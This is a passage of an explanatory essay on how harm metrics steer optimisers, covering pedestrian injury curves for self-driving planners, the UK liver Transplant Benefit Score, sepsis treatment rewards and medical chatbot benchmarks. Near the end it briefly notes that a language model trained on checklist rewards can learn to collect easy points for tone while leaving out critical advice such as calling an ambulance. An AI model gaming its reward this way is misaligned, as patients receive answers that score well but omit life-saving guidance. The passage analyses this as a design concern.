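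Curves at several thresholds can distinguish crashes that look equal on a single MAIS3+ curve, because subtracting each curve from the one for the grade below gives the chance of each grade. The table shows two invented crashes in which a pedestrian has the same 20% chance of an injury of grade 3 or higher. The last row uses the US fractions, counts every injury above grade 4 as critical and leaves out lesser injuries.

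| Chance of each injury | Crash A | Crash B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 12% | 5% |
| Grade 4 | 6% | 3% |
| Grade 5 or higher | 2% | 12% |
| Harm score on a MAIS3+ curve | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harm in deaths, using the US fractions | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A planner with all these curves could count crash B as twice as bad as crash A. But the curves only estimate how likely each injury is. We can't tell from them whether Waymo's driving software predicts injuries when it chooses a path, or how many minor injuries it treats as equal to a serious one. No robotaxi operator appears to have published the cost function or reward that its cars use. Anyone can download the Munich planner and change its weights, but its published tests took place in simulation.

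## Does leaving out age, sex and disability make a metric neutral?

Geisslinger and colleagues left age, gender and quality of life out of their harm score, partly because ethics committees had asked designers to do so. The most influential request came from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose ninth rule prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

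A metric that leaves out age, sex and disability gives every life equal value, but it also treats everyone as equally strong physically. This is false, and the error can put frail people in more danger.

### The case for leaving them out

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, defended the rule in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. When an interviewer asked whether a car that cannot avoid a collision should hit a child or an older person, Lütge replied that the choice should not depend on age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable. On this view, a car may not use fair innings, expected life-years or quality weights to choose whom it hits, even if its designers meant well.

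In 2021 Germany wrote a version of the rule into its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). If a driverless car's crash-avoidance system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must give no further weight to personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act doesn't define these characteristics. They question whether obeying traffic rules counts as one, which matters for any planner that gives less weight to a jaywalker's risk.

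The European Commission's expert group also endorsed the ban. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, add that it may be impermissible to let a car actively choose to collide with a particular individual at all. They also raise a privacy problem, because software can infer a person's disability or ethnicity from data that the law does not class as personal. A car that estimated every pedestrian's frailty would make such inferences about strangers without their consent.

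Discrimination law supports the ban up to a point. The expert group tells manufacturers to obey EU non-discrimination law where it applies, and a car that took less care around disabled pedestrians would clearly go against that advice. However, EU law also recognises indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. A harm curve that ignores age could be such a rule. But the EU's main directive on age and disability covers only employment, so it is unclear whether anyone could bring such a case.

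There is also a practical argument for leaving these traits out. A car's software can only guess at a person's age from the height, clothing and gait that its cameras pick up. It may mistake a short adult for a child, or miss the frailty of a 70-year-old in running clothes. If the guesses are less accurate for some groups than for others, using them could add a new unfairness.

### Valuing a life and predicting an injury

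A planner can use someone's age in two ways. It can value their life or health differently, as with DALYs, where a death at 25 counts as 58 lost years and a death at 75 as 12. Or it can predict how badly a given impact would hurt them, and then count the injury the same whoever suffers it. Lütge's argument from dignity is about the first use, but a planner that doesn't know anyone's age can't do either.

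The best recent figures for prediction come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. For a vehicle with a bonnet of average height, and with sex set at the sample's average, the chance p of a MAIS3+ injury or death is

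p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = −0.460 + 0.091 × (speed − 42.79) + 0.029 × (age − 42.42)

where speed is the impact speed in km/h and age is in years. The table gives the results for three ages.

| Impact speed | Age 30 | Age 42 (sample average) | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| 30 km/h | 12% | 16% | 30% |
| 40 km/h | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 50 km/h | 46% | 55% | 73% |

At 40 km/h, the 70-year-old is twice as likely as the 30-year-old to be seriously injured or killed. A planner that ignored age would use something close to the middle column for everyone, which means treating every pedestrian as about 42 years old.

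Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, also found an age effect in older data, from US crashes between 1994 and 1998. A 70-year-old had about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit by a vehicle going 10.4 mph faster (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 15.4). In Monfort and Mueller's formula for death, the same 40-year age gap is equivalent to only about 6 mph, and the age effect falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.087). Age clearly matters, but the size of its effect on deaths is still uncertain.

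Neither set of curves covers children. Tefft left out everyone under 15 because only five of them had died, too few to analyse. Monfort and Mueller left out those aged 15 or younger because a bonnet hits a short person differently. A designer who wanted to predict injury by age would therefore have to guess for children, whom most people would probably want to protect first.

### How an age-blind curve steers risk

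Suppose a car on a narrow street can pass closer to either a 30-year-old or a 70-year-old, and any collision would be at 40 km/h. In 10,000 such encounters, the car would hit the 30-year-old 12 times if it always passed closer to the 30-year-old, and the 70-year-old 10 times if it always passed closer to the 70-year-old.

| Per 10,000 encounters | Passing closer to the 30-year-old | Passing closer to the 70-year-old |
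|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 12 | 10 |
| Serious injuries or deaths, ignoring age | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Serious injuries or deaths, using age | 3.1 | 5.2 |

An age-blind planner estimates 3.9 serious injuries or deaths if it passes closer to the younger person and 3.3 if it passes closer to the older one, so it passes closer to the older person. If Monfort and Mueller's curves are right, that choice results in 5.2 serious injuries or deaths, while passing closer to the younger person would have resulted in 3.1. The planner makes this mistake whenever the chance of hitting the older person is lower than the chance of hitting the younger one, but more than about half of it.

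The result doesn't depend on the exact size of the age effect. Monfort and Mueller estimate that each extra year multiplies the odds of a serious injury or death by 1.03, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.06. Even at 1.01, passing closer to the younger person does slightly less harm (3.6 against 3.9).

Using age can also reduce harm even with a fair number of sensor errors. If the software mixed up the two people, it would make the same choice here as the age-blind planner. Mix-ups do more harm in the reverse case, where the car would hit the older person 12 times and the younger one 10 times, because the age-blind planner chooses correctly. If both cases were equally common and the errors were random, using age would still do less harm overall as long as the software confused the two people less than about 37% of the time. But if the software mainly misjudged the age of people with darker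 skin, for example, it could reduce total harm while increasing the harm to them.

These calculations count every injury the same, whoever has it. Valuing by age can change whom a planner protects. Under Monfort and Mueller's formula, a 25-year-old hit at 50 km/h has about a 5% chance of dying, and a 75-year-old about 20%. If the car is equally likely to hit either, a planner that counts deaths protects the older person, but one that counts lost years protects the younger, whose expected loss is about 3.0 years (0.051 × 58 remaining years), compared with about 2.3 for the older person (0.195 × 12).

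The 30-year-old in the narrow street might still object to facing more risk for being sturdy. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a similar problem, in which a car that minimises injury must choose between two motorcyclists and would steer towards the one wearing a helmet, penalising the more careful rider. Nobody chooses to be 30, so using age would not discourage good behaviour, but it would still put the extra risk on whoever could best withstand it. People will disagree about whether that is fair. The age-blind planner puts extra risk on the older person instead, without anyone having decided that it should.

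### What the German and EU rules allow

The German rules seem to differ on whether a system may use personal features such as age to predict injuries. The ethics commission prohibited "any distinction" by personal features, which seems to cover an injury curve that varies with age. The road traffic act prohibits "weitere Gewichtung" (further weighting), so a planner that predicted injuries by age but weighted them equally might comply. Kriebitz and colleagues translate the clause as requiring a system that "does not factor in personal characteristics", which would rule out using age for either prediction or weighting.

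The commission also thought that programming software to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. An age-blind planner doesn't clearly pass this test, because even before anyone knows who will be hit, older people can know that the planner will underestimate how badly a collision would injure them.

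The EU group explicitly allows cars to treat people differently outside unavoidable crashes. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend identifying groups that suffer a lot of harm relative to the time they spend on the road, and having cars give them more room or slow down near them. Their examples include cyclists, young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired vision. They say that giving cyclists more space would correct an existing inequality without valuing their safety more highly than other people's. The car must reliably recognise the group, they add, and the extra protection must not raise the total harm to any other group.

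The two approaches are awkward to program together. A car may detect a wheelchair and slow down, but under the commission's rule it must ignore the wheelchair a moment later if a crash becomes unavoidable. Bonnefon and colleagues say it may be hard to identify the exact moment when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. A planner that recalculates everyone's risk many times a second with the same formula has no natural point at which to discard the information.

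### Sex and the male crash-test dummy

The evidence for using sex to predict pedestrian injuries is much weaker. Monfort and Mueller found no significant difference between men and women at any of three severity levels, but with only 202 people they could not rule out a large one. For MAIS3+ injuries or deaths, the odds for men could be anywhere from about a third to more than twice the odds for women. A designer who left sex out of a pedestrian injury curve would therefore lose little accuracy that anyone can currently measure.

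Sex has had more attention in research on people inside cars. Forman and colleagues (2019), in *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet*, estimated that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than belted men, after adjusting for factors such as crash severity and age. Brumbelow and Jermakian (2022), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, attributed much of the gap to the kinds of cars women drive and the crashes they are in, though women still had more leg injuries in comparable crashes. If women are hurt more because their cars are lighter, a planner that already accounts for the car's mass could count the same danger twice by adding sex.

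Crash tests show how a measure can be built around one sex even when sex isn't one of its inputs. For decades, the standard dummy in frontal tests has represented a mid-size man. The small female dummy that regulators also use is largely a scaled-down version of the male one, so it doesn't reproduce sex differences in the shape of the pelvis or neck. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation unveiled the design of a more realistic female dummy, the THOR-05F, but car makers won't have to test with it unless the safety standards change. The new dummy also represents a small woman, so there would still be no dummy for a woman of average size.

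A seat belt tuned to minimise the forces on a male crash-test dummy will best suit bodies like the dummy's, though the engineer who tuned it has not decided that women matter less. Software that used an injury curve fitted to data from such tests would have the same bias, even if the curve's formula had no term for sex.

### Disabled road users

Far less is known about disabled people. *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated that wheelchair users were 36% more likely than the general population to die as pedestrians between 2006 and 2012. Kraemer and Benton combined federal crash records with news reports because neither source captured all the deaths. In about three-quarters of the crashes, they found no sign that the driver had tried to avoid the collision.

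That figure can't be turned into an injury risk function. It is a yearly death rate per person, and it could be high because drivers hit wheelchair users more often, because the impacts injure them more severely, or both. If the main cause is that drivers don't see people sitting below their line of sight, better detection would help more than a new harm curve.

The impacts may also be worse for wheelchair users. Monfort and Mueller explain that a tall vehicle is dangerous partly because the front edge of its bonnet can be higher than a pedestrian's centre of gravity, so it hits the torso and throws the person forward. Someone sitting in a wheelchair is lower than a standing pedestrian. This is only an inference from how standing adults are hurt, and the existing curves can't confirm it. The investigation that supplied Tefft's data excluded anyone sitting or lying in the road, which may also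 have excluded wheelchair users.

Omissions like these rarely look like decisions about disability. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems become biased through choices that each seem neutral, such as how to define the problem and which data to use. It contrasts a medical model of disability, which covers impairments, with a social model, which also covers barriers in the environment. Its examples come from healthcare and benefits, but the contrast applies to roads too. A self-driving car's planner built on the medical model would try to detect who is impaired, while one built on the social model might instead learn where missing kerb ramps force wheelchair users into the carriageway, and slow down there whether or not it had detected anyone.

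### Can a car protect frail people without identifying them?

A car could slow down for everyone instead of predicting injury person by person. In the table of injury risks above, cutting the impact speed from 40 to 30 km/h reduces the 30-year-old's risk by 13 percentage points and the 70-year-old's by 22. The older person benefits more, without the car using any information about either of them. Bonnefon and colleagues also call lower speed and preventive manoeuvres the best way to reduce risk.

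A rule set for the frailest pedestrians would slow traffic. Road-safety experts often treat a 10% chance of a MAIS3+ injury as the limit of a safe impact, and Monfort and Mueller's average pedestrian reaches that risk when hit at 24 km/h. At that speed the 70-year-old's risk is already about 20%. Keeping it to 10% would mean an impact speed of no more than about 15 km/h. Cars usually brake before a collision, so they could travel faster than this, but they would still have to slow down wherever somebody might step out.

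Using the 70-year-old's curve for every pedestrian also wouldn't fix the choice in the narrow street. The planner would score the two sides at 6.3 and 5.2 and still pass closer to the older person, because a single curve raises or lowers both scores together. Uniform caution therefore works when the car is trading safety against speed, which happens on every trip, but not when it is trading one pedestrian's safety against another's, which should be much rarer.

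The Munich planner uses coarse categories, separating pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles. This captures a large difference in vulnerability that a camera can detect fairly well, but it leaves out differences among pedestrians.

Designers could improve predictions considerably without using any personal trait. Monfort and Mueller found that, at an average impact speed, replacing a car of typical height with a typical pickup truck raises the risk of a MAIS3+ injury or death from 29% to 60%. That increase is about as large as the effect of being 70 years old instead of 30 at 40 km/h. The Munich formula leaves out bonnet height, even though it can be known exactly for the vehicle using the formula.

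The most serious objection to prediction by trait is that it can reintroduce judgments about whose harm matters more. A planner that predicts how much ability each person would lose, as the Functional Capacity Index is meant to, would count a crushed leg as a smaller loss for someone who already cannot walk, and might steer towards a wheelchair user for that reason. Even if the prediction were accurate, the outcome would be the double jeopardy that Harris described. Predicting survival raises the same problem, because a planner that estimates whether a 75-year-old will recover could easily be extended to count the years they have left.

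A designer could let traits such as age change the estimated probability of a grade 4 chest injury, but not how much that injury counts. This would block both of the examples above, but it would also prevent a planner from accounting for the fact that a broken wrist is worse for someone who pushes a wheelchair. The designer would still have to decide how many traits to use. Tefft's model for the risk of death also included height, weight and body mass index, and a planner designed for the most accurate prediction would try to estimate all of them from a camera image.

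Developers can also use age, sex and disability in testing without having the car use them on the road. Koopman and Widen list older people and people with impaired mobility or senses among the groups onto whom automated cars might shift risk. A developer could look for such shifts by simulating crashes with age-specific curves and by comparing real injuries across groups. If one group was doing badly, the developer could change speeds and clearances for everyone, so the car wouldn't have to guess strangers' ages. Hospital records already contain the age and sex of most people injured in crashes, but developers would probably have to start collecting data on disability themselves.

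## What happens when a medical algorithm optimises survival?

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) uses patients' ages, diagnoses and blood results to rank them for donor livers by how much longer each would live with a transplant. It has probably prevented some deaths, but it has also put older patients ahead of younger ones who could have gained decades, largely because it counts only five years of survival.

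The designers had to choose a goal before writing a formula. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three candidates. Need puts the sickest patients first, utility puts first those likely to live longest with the new liver, and benefit puts first those whose lives a transplant would extend most. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in 2013 had to look for a scheme that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended benefit in November 2014, and the scheme began in March 2018.

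### From hospital records to a ranking

For a given patient and donor liver, the score is

TBS = U − N

where U is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the five years after receiving that liver, and N is the number of days they can expect to live in the next five years without a transplant. Neither can exceed 1,826 days.

Statisticians estimated the two parts separately. According to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, they based the original N on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the original U on 3,484 transplants in the same years. N is harder to estimate because doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, and nobody knows how long those patients would have lived without one. Dropping them from the data on the day of their transplant would have made waiting look safer than it was,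 so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

A 2022 update dropped some of the score's 28 original factors because they didn't clearly help predict survival. The policy in force since October 2025 lists 16 patient factors and six donor factors. Some of these factors may measure more than their names suggest. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out that hepatitis C status could partly stand in for future drug use, because people can catch the virus by injecting drugs. The current score uses hepatitis C status only for patients with liver cancer.

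The score applies only to livers from donors who died of brain death, about half of all donor livers. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre and the doctors there choose the patient. People with sudden liver failure and a few other groups come before anyone on the scored list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the score guided offers of 68% of livers from brain-death donors in the scheme's first two years.

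A computer also randomly picks a tenth of the livers that reach the main adult list and reserves them for people with "variant syndromes". These include illnesses that can ruin a life without showing up in the usual measures of liver failure, such as itching so severe that the patient can hardly sleep. Patients on this list are ranked by waiting time. The tenth matches their share of new registrations, so nobody had to decide how many years of itching are as bad as a death. But this quota would stay the same if a new drug stopped the itching or if the itching became twice as bad.

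### Two patients and a five-year limit

Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a 30-year-old would live three more years without a transplant and 35 with one, and that a 65-year-old would live one more year without a transplant and 12 with one. The table shows each patient's gain from a transplant if the score stopped counting survival after different numbers of years.

| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
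|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 2 | 4 | The 65-year-old |
| First 10 | 7 | 9 | The 65-year-old |
| First 15 | 12 | 11 | The 30-year-old |
| All | 32 | 11 | The 30-year-old |

If the score counts only five years of survival, the older patient's gain is twice the 30-year-old's, although the 30-year-old would gain almost three times as many years in total. The older patient would still come first with a ten-year limit, and the 30-year-old comes first only if the score counts more than 14 years.

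This doesn't prove that the 65-year-old should lose the liver. N is calculated as if a patient who misses this liver never gets another, but the 30-year-old has three years in which one might turn up. If a second suitable liver arrives in two years, giving the first to the 65-year-old saves both patients, while giving it to the 30-year-old saves only one. A short limit therefore has some of the advantages of a rule based on urgency. This holds only if the second liver arrives while the younger patient is still well enough for surgery and no new, more urgent 65-year-old joins the list in the meantime.

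The actual predictions follow the same pattern. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites modelling that applied the score to people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. The modellers had complete records for 1,808 patients whose disease was severe enough for them to join the list, and added synthetic data. The two age groups in the table were equally ill by the usual blood-test scores.

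| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant (N) | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant (U) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from survival without a transplant. Most people live for most of the five years after a transplant, so U is similar for everybody and hardly affects the ranking. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though its designers chose it over a need-based system to account for survival after a transplant.

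The designers chose five years because they had ready access to only five years of data. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. Narayanan and colleagues could not tell why the warning had no effect. They add that public descriptions of the scheme focus on the inputs, although the predicted quantity often matters more for fairness. Someone could have checked all 28 original factors for bias and still missed the effect of the five-year limit.

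### Fewer deaths and longer waits

Allen and colleagues, some of whom had designed and run the scheme, compared national records from before and after March 2018. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

This is good evidence that the reform as a whole helped, but weaker evidence that the score itself did. A national waiting list replaced the regional ones at the same time, allowing very sick patients to receive livers from other regions, which could have saved lives under almost any sensible ranking. Allen and colleagues also simulated allocation by need alone, utility alone and benefit, and judged benefit the best, but their results depend on the survival models being right.

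Later figures are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the variation isn't all due to the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

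The ages of people receiving livers donated after brain death changed, although the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than the over-60s, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. These are averages from records and aren't adjusted for how ill people were.

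Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, had been on the waiting list for two years. Narayanan and colleagues, citing a Financial Times investigation, write that she discovered the score by accident and that the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She then found a web calculator that a surgeon's team had built and could see how changing the age changed the score, but neither she nor her doctors could appeal.

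A liver specialist told the same newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That may be nearly true of the score, but younger people still got transplants. In the scheme's first full financial year, 51% of the people aged 17 to 29 on the list (49 of 96) received a liver from a brain-dead donor, compared with 39% of those in their thirties (42 of 109) and 55% of those in their sixties (208 of 379). Some of these livers reached patients by routes other than a high score, for instance after centres had turned them down for the patients at the top of the ranking.

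Deaths in the same year help explain why the scheme's supporters defend it. One of the 96 people aged 17 to 29 (about 1%) died or became too ill for surgery, compared with 26 of the 379 people in their sixties (about 7%). So did seven of the 109 people in their thirties (about 6%), so waiting was risky for them too.

### When cancer seemed to prolong life

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, added liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. Adding a small cancer roughly doubled their predicted survival time without a transplant, which makes no medical sense. Patients predicted to live longer without a transplant are scored as having less need, so developing cancer reduced a person's chance of being offered a liver.

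The likely cause is that the score used separate formulas for people with and without cancer, each fitted to a different group of patients. Those who joined the list with cancer tended to have livers that still worked fairly well. Each formula could describe its own group reasonably, but every ranking compared results from the two formulas, and that comparison could give absurd results. During most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score, and they were about 1.6 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

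When statisticians tried to fix this, they found that the results depended heavily on a seemingly trivial setting, the reference year for new patients. The formulas needed one because survival on the list had changed over the years. The original version treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. The results paper accompanying the 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, tested other choices on 1,194 real registrations and 559 donor livers. The table shows four of the 14 simulations.

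| Version of the score | Deaths or removals for deterioration | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest reference year | 51 | 15 (3%) | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest reference year | 45 | 116 (21%) | 3,740 |
| Recommended update | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

Moving the reference year raised cancer patients' share of first offers from 3% to 21%. It also prevented six deaths or removals from the list, but lost 391 patient-years. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires a value judgment about whether preventing one death or removal is worth losing about 65 patient-years.

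The working group handled this partly by ruling out versions that gave cancer patients far less or far more than their 21% share of the waiting list. By the group's estimate, the version it recommended gave about 5% fewer patient-years than the existing scheme. In effect, the group gave up some of the total that the score was supposed to maximise so that cancer patients would have a fairer chance. That seems reasonable, but the formula has no term for fairness between diseases, so the group had to make the scheme fairer by choosing among survival models.

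The recommended version also relied less on the registry. So few patients were still waiting after two years that the data couldn't support a five-year curve, so the group built one from published studies instead. The update took effect in October 2022. The simulations had predicted that it would send still fewer livers to the young, because cancer patients tend to be older. People aged 17 to 29 would receive 37, compared with the 49 they had actually received. In May 2023 the service made another correction, setting the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for people without cancer.

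### The defence and the review

Supporters of the scheme say it fulfils a transplant service's first duty. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. Specialists replying to Attia and colleagues in The Lancet also gave a medical reason for the cancer scores. According to a reader's summary under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the specialists argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and that cancer often returns after an early transplant.

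Menon's point is correct as long as livers are scarce, but it applies equally to the five-year limit, which already favours one group. The surgeon Nigel Heaton gave a better reason to worry about long waits. He told the BBC that younger patients may not die immediately but they deteriorate, which makes an eventual transplant less likely to succeed. If this is common, waiting erodes the safety margin that the scheme relies on when it makes them wait.

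The patient organisations also wanted the score to count quality of life. Their statement quotes a patient, transplanted at 27, who had secretly planned suicide while waiting. Counting quality would help younger patients who wait longest. In the example above, suppose a year of life is worth 0.4 of a healthy year before a transplant and 0.9 afterwards. Over five years the 30-year-old would gain 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3 QALYs and the 65-year-old 4.5 − 0.4 = 4.1, so the gap would shrink from two years to 0.8 QALYs. But a patient with a disability that the new liver would not cure would gain fewer QALYs than either, which is the double jeopardy that Harris objected to.

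A national review reported in 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft that September, the review recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical information. It also recommended an appeals process, a public calculator, and no longer using age as an unadjusted factor. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. It welcomed nearly all of the recommendations but complained that the service had left agreed changes undone for more than five years.

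Removing age would stop the score from ranking a 65-year-old above an equally ill 30-year-old. But if older people die sooner with the same blood results, removing it would cause some deaths on the waiting list that the present score prevents. Narayanan and colleagues would rather keep age and constrain the ranking so that the distribution of recipients' ages matches what the public considers fair. That would keep the better predictions, but somebody would have to set the target age distribution.

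The review is finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the critics who exposed the cancer problem. No launch date seems to have been publicly announced since, and the October 2025 policy still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

### Sepsis programs and the 90-day reward

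The Transplant Benefit Score at least counts each extra day of life within its limit. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used a simpler objective. They trained a program on US hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The program gained 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost 100 if the patient had died.

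If p is the chance of survival, the expected reward is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, ignoring a small discount for delay. The program therefore picks whichever treatment gives the higher p. Suppose that out of 100 patients, one treatment would leave 81 alive, 30 of them with permanent kidney failure, and another would leave 80 alive, five of them with kidney failure. The expected reward is 62 for the first treatment and 60 for the second, so the program picks the first. This prevents one death but causes 25 more cases of kidney failure. The program would make the same choice if it caused 75 more, because the reward depends only on survival. A person who thought one death was as bad as 20 cases of kidney failure would choose the second treatment.

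Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the program's recommendations. As with the sedation program, this is only a correlation in old records, and doctors tend to give the largest doses to the sickest patients.

Newer programs usually optimise more than survival. *medDreamer* also rewards better SOFA (organ-failure) scores and lactate levels, which gives a program useful feedback during the stay instead of a single result at the end. But this also determines how much improvement in those measures can offset a death. If a one-point improvement in SOFA added 1 to the total reward and a death subtracted 20, an average SOFA improvement of more than 0.2 points would outweigh one extra death per 100 patients. Designers who choose such numbers to make training work well may not notice that they are also deciding how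 much SOFA improvement outweighs a death.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns its reward from preferences between patients' courses of treatment, derived from clinical notes. Notes can include details that organ scores leave out, such as confusion or a slow recovery, but they also depend on what staff thought worth writing down. Neither approach gives much weight to disability that appears after discharge. A patient whose organs recover but who can't return to work a year later will look like a success in SOFA, and a note written at discharge can't record what happens afterwards.

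### Points for medical advice

Medical chatbots give advice on everything from rashes to chest pain, so survival is too rarely at stake and too distant from the advice to grade them by. Their designers use checklists or expert ratings instead. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. For these conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria for good and bad answers and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

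HealthBench penalises omissions, because an answer that leaves out advice doesn't earn the points for it. But it also lets an answer's good qualities make up for a dangerous gap. Suppose a user describes symptoms of a heart attack, and the physicians award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining the possible cause, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for clear language. An answer that earns everything except the ambulance points scores 10 out of 20, the same as an answer that says only to call an ambulance. These points are invented, but any system that adds points across criteria can produce such ties.

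OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at the release, 60%, while its older GPT-4o scored 32%. Average scores don't show the occasional bad answer, which could be the only one a patient receives, so the researchers also scored the worst of several attempts at each conversation. With 16 attempts, o3's score fell by about a third.

NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scores actions instead of whole answers, and it gives no credit for polite or clear writing. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, across 100 real cases and judged how much harm a wrong choice could do. Recommending a harmful action counts as an error, and so does failing to recommend a necessary one. A chatbot that refused to answer would make no harmful recommendations but would do very badly on omissions.

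Wu and colleagues tested 31 language models and reported in 2025 that the worst made severe errors in about 22% of cases. The best did better on safety than general physicians who answered the same cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

Both benchmarks were published as tests, and a test doesn't change a model's answers by itself, but their kind of checklist can also be used for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with medical checklists similar to HealthBench's, using the points as its reward, and its HealthBench scores improved. A model trained this way can learn to collect the easy points for tone and explanation. Whether it also learns to mention the ambulance depends on how many points someone assigned to mentioning it.

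## How much do the weights change what an optimiser does?

The effect of changing a weight in a harm metric depends on the options available to the system. Adding a few points to one line of a checklist could make a chatbot mention an ambulance, but other changes would leave a system's behaviour unchanged. Working through a single choice under several metrics helps show why.

### One choice under four metrics

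Suppose a car cannot avoid a crash and must injure either one person at level 4 or N people at level 3. Both outcomes are certain, and nobody else is hurt. Each metric has a break-even N at which the two outcomes score the same. A program that minimises harm injures the N people if N is below that value and the one person if N is above it.

| Metric | One level 4 injury | One level 3 injury | Break-even N | Choice if N = 2 | Choice if N = 5 |
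|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of MAIS3+ injuries | 1 | 1 | 1 | Injure the one | Injure the one |
| Grades treated as numbers | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | Injure the one | Injure the one |
| US transport fractions | 0.266 | 0.105 | 2.5 | Injure the two | Injure the one |
| Factorial-squared costs | 576 | 36 | 16 | Injure the two | Injure the five |

Trottenberg and Rivkin give the US fractions, and Pickering and Burnham give the factorial-squared costs. Pickering and Burnham's levels describe impact speed and crumpling rather than AIS grades, so applying their costs here is only an illustration.

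N can also be a ratio of probabilities. A planner multiplies harm by probability, so it faces the N = 2 choice whenever one path carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a level 4 injury and another carries a 2 in 10,000 chance of a level 3 injury. Cars weigh small probabilities like these against each other all the time, even though they should very rarely have to choose whom to hit.

Describing the injuries more precisely can also change the answer. Spicer and Miller estimate that a survivor of a grade 4 spinal injury loses 7.2 times as many discounted QALYs as a survivor of a grade 3 leg fracture, so the break-even N for those two injuries is 7.2. An analyst who used the US fractions would injure the one person rather than the five. But if the one person would suffer the spinal injury and the five would each suffer a leg fracture, the research behind those fractions would support injuring the five.

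### When the weights make no difference

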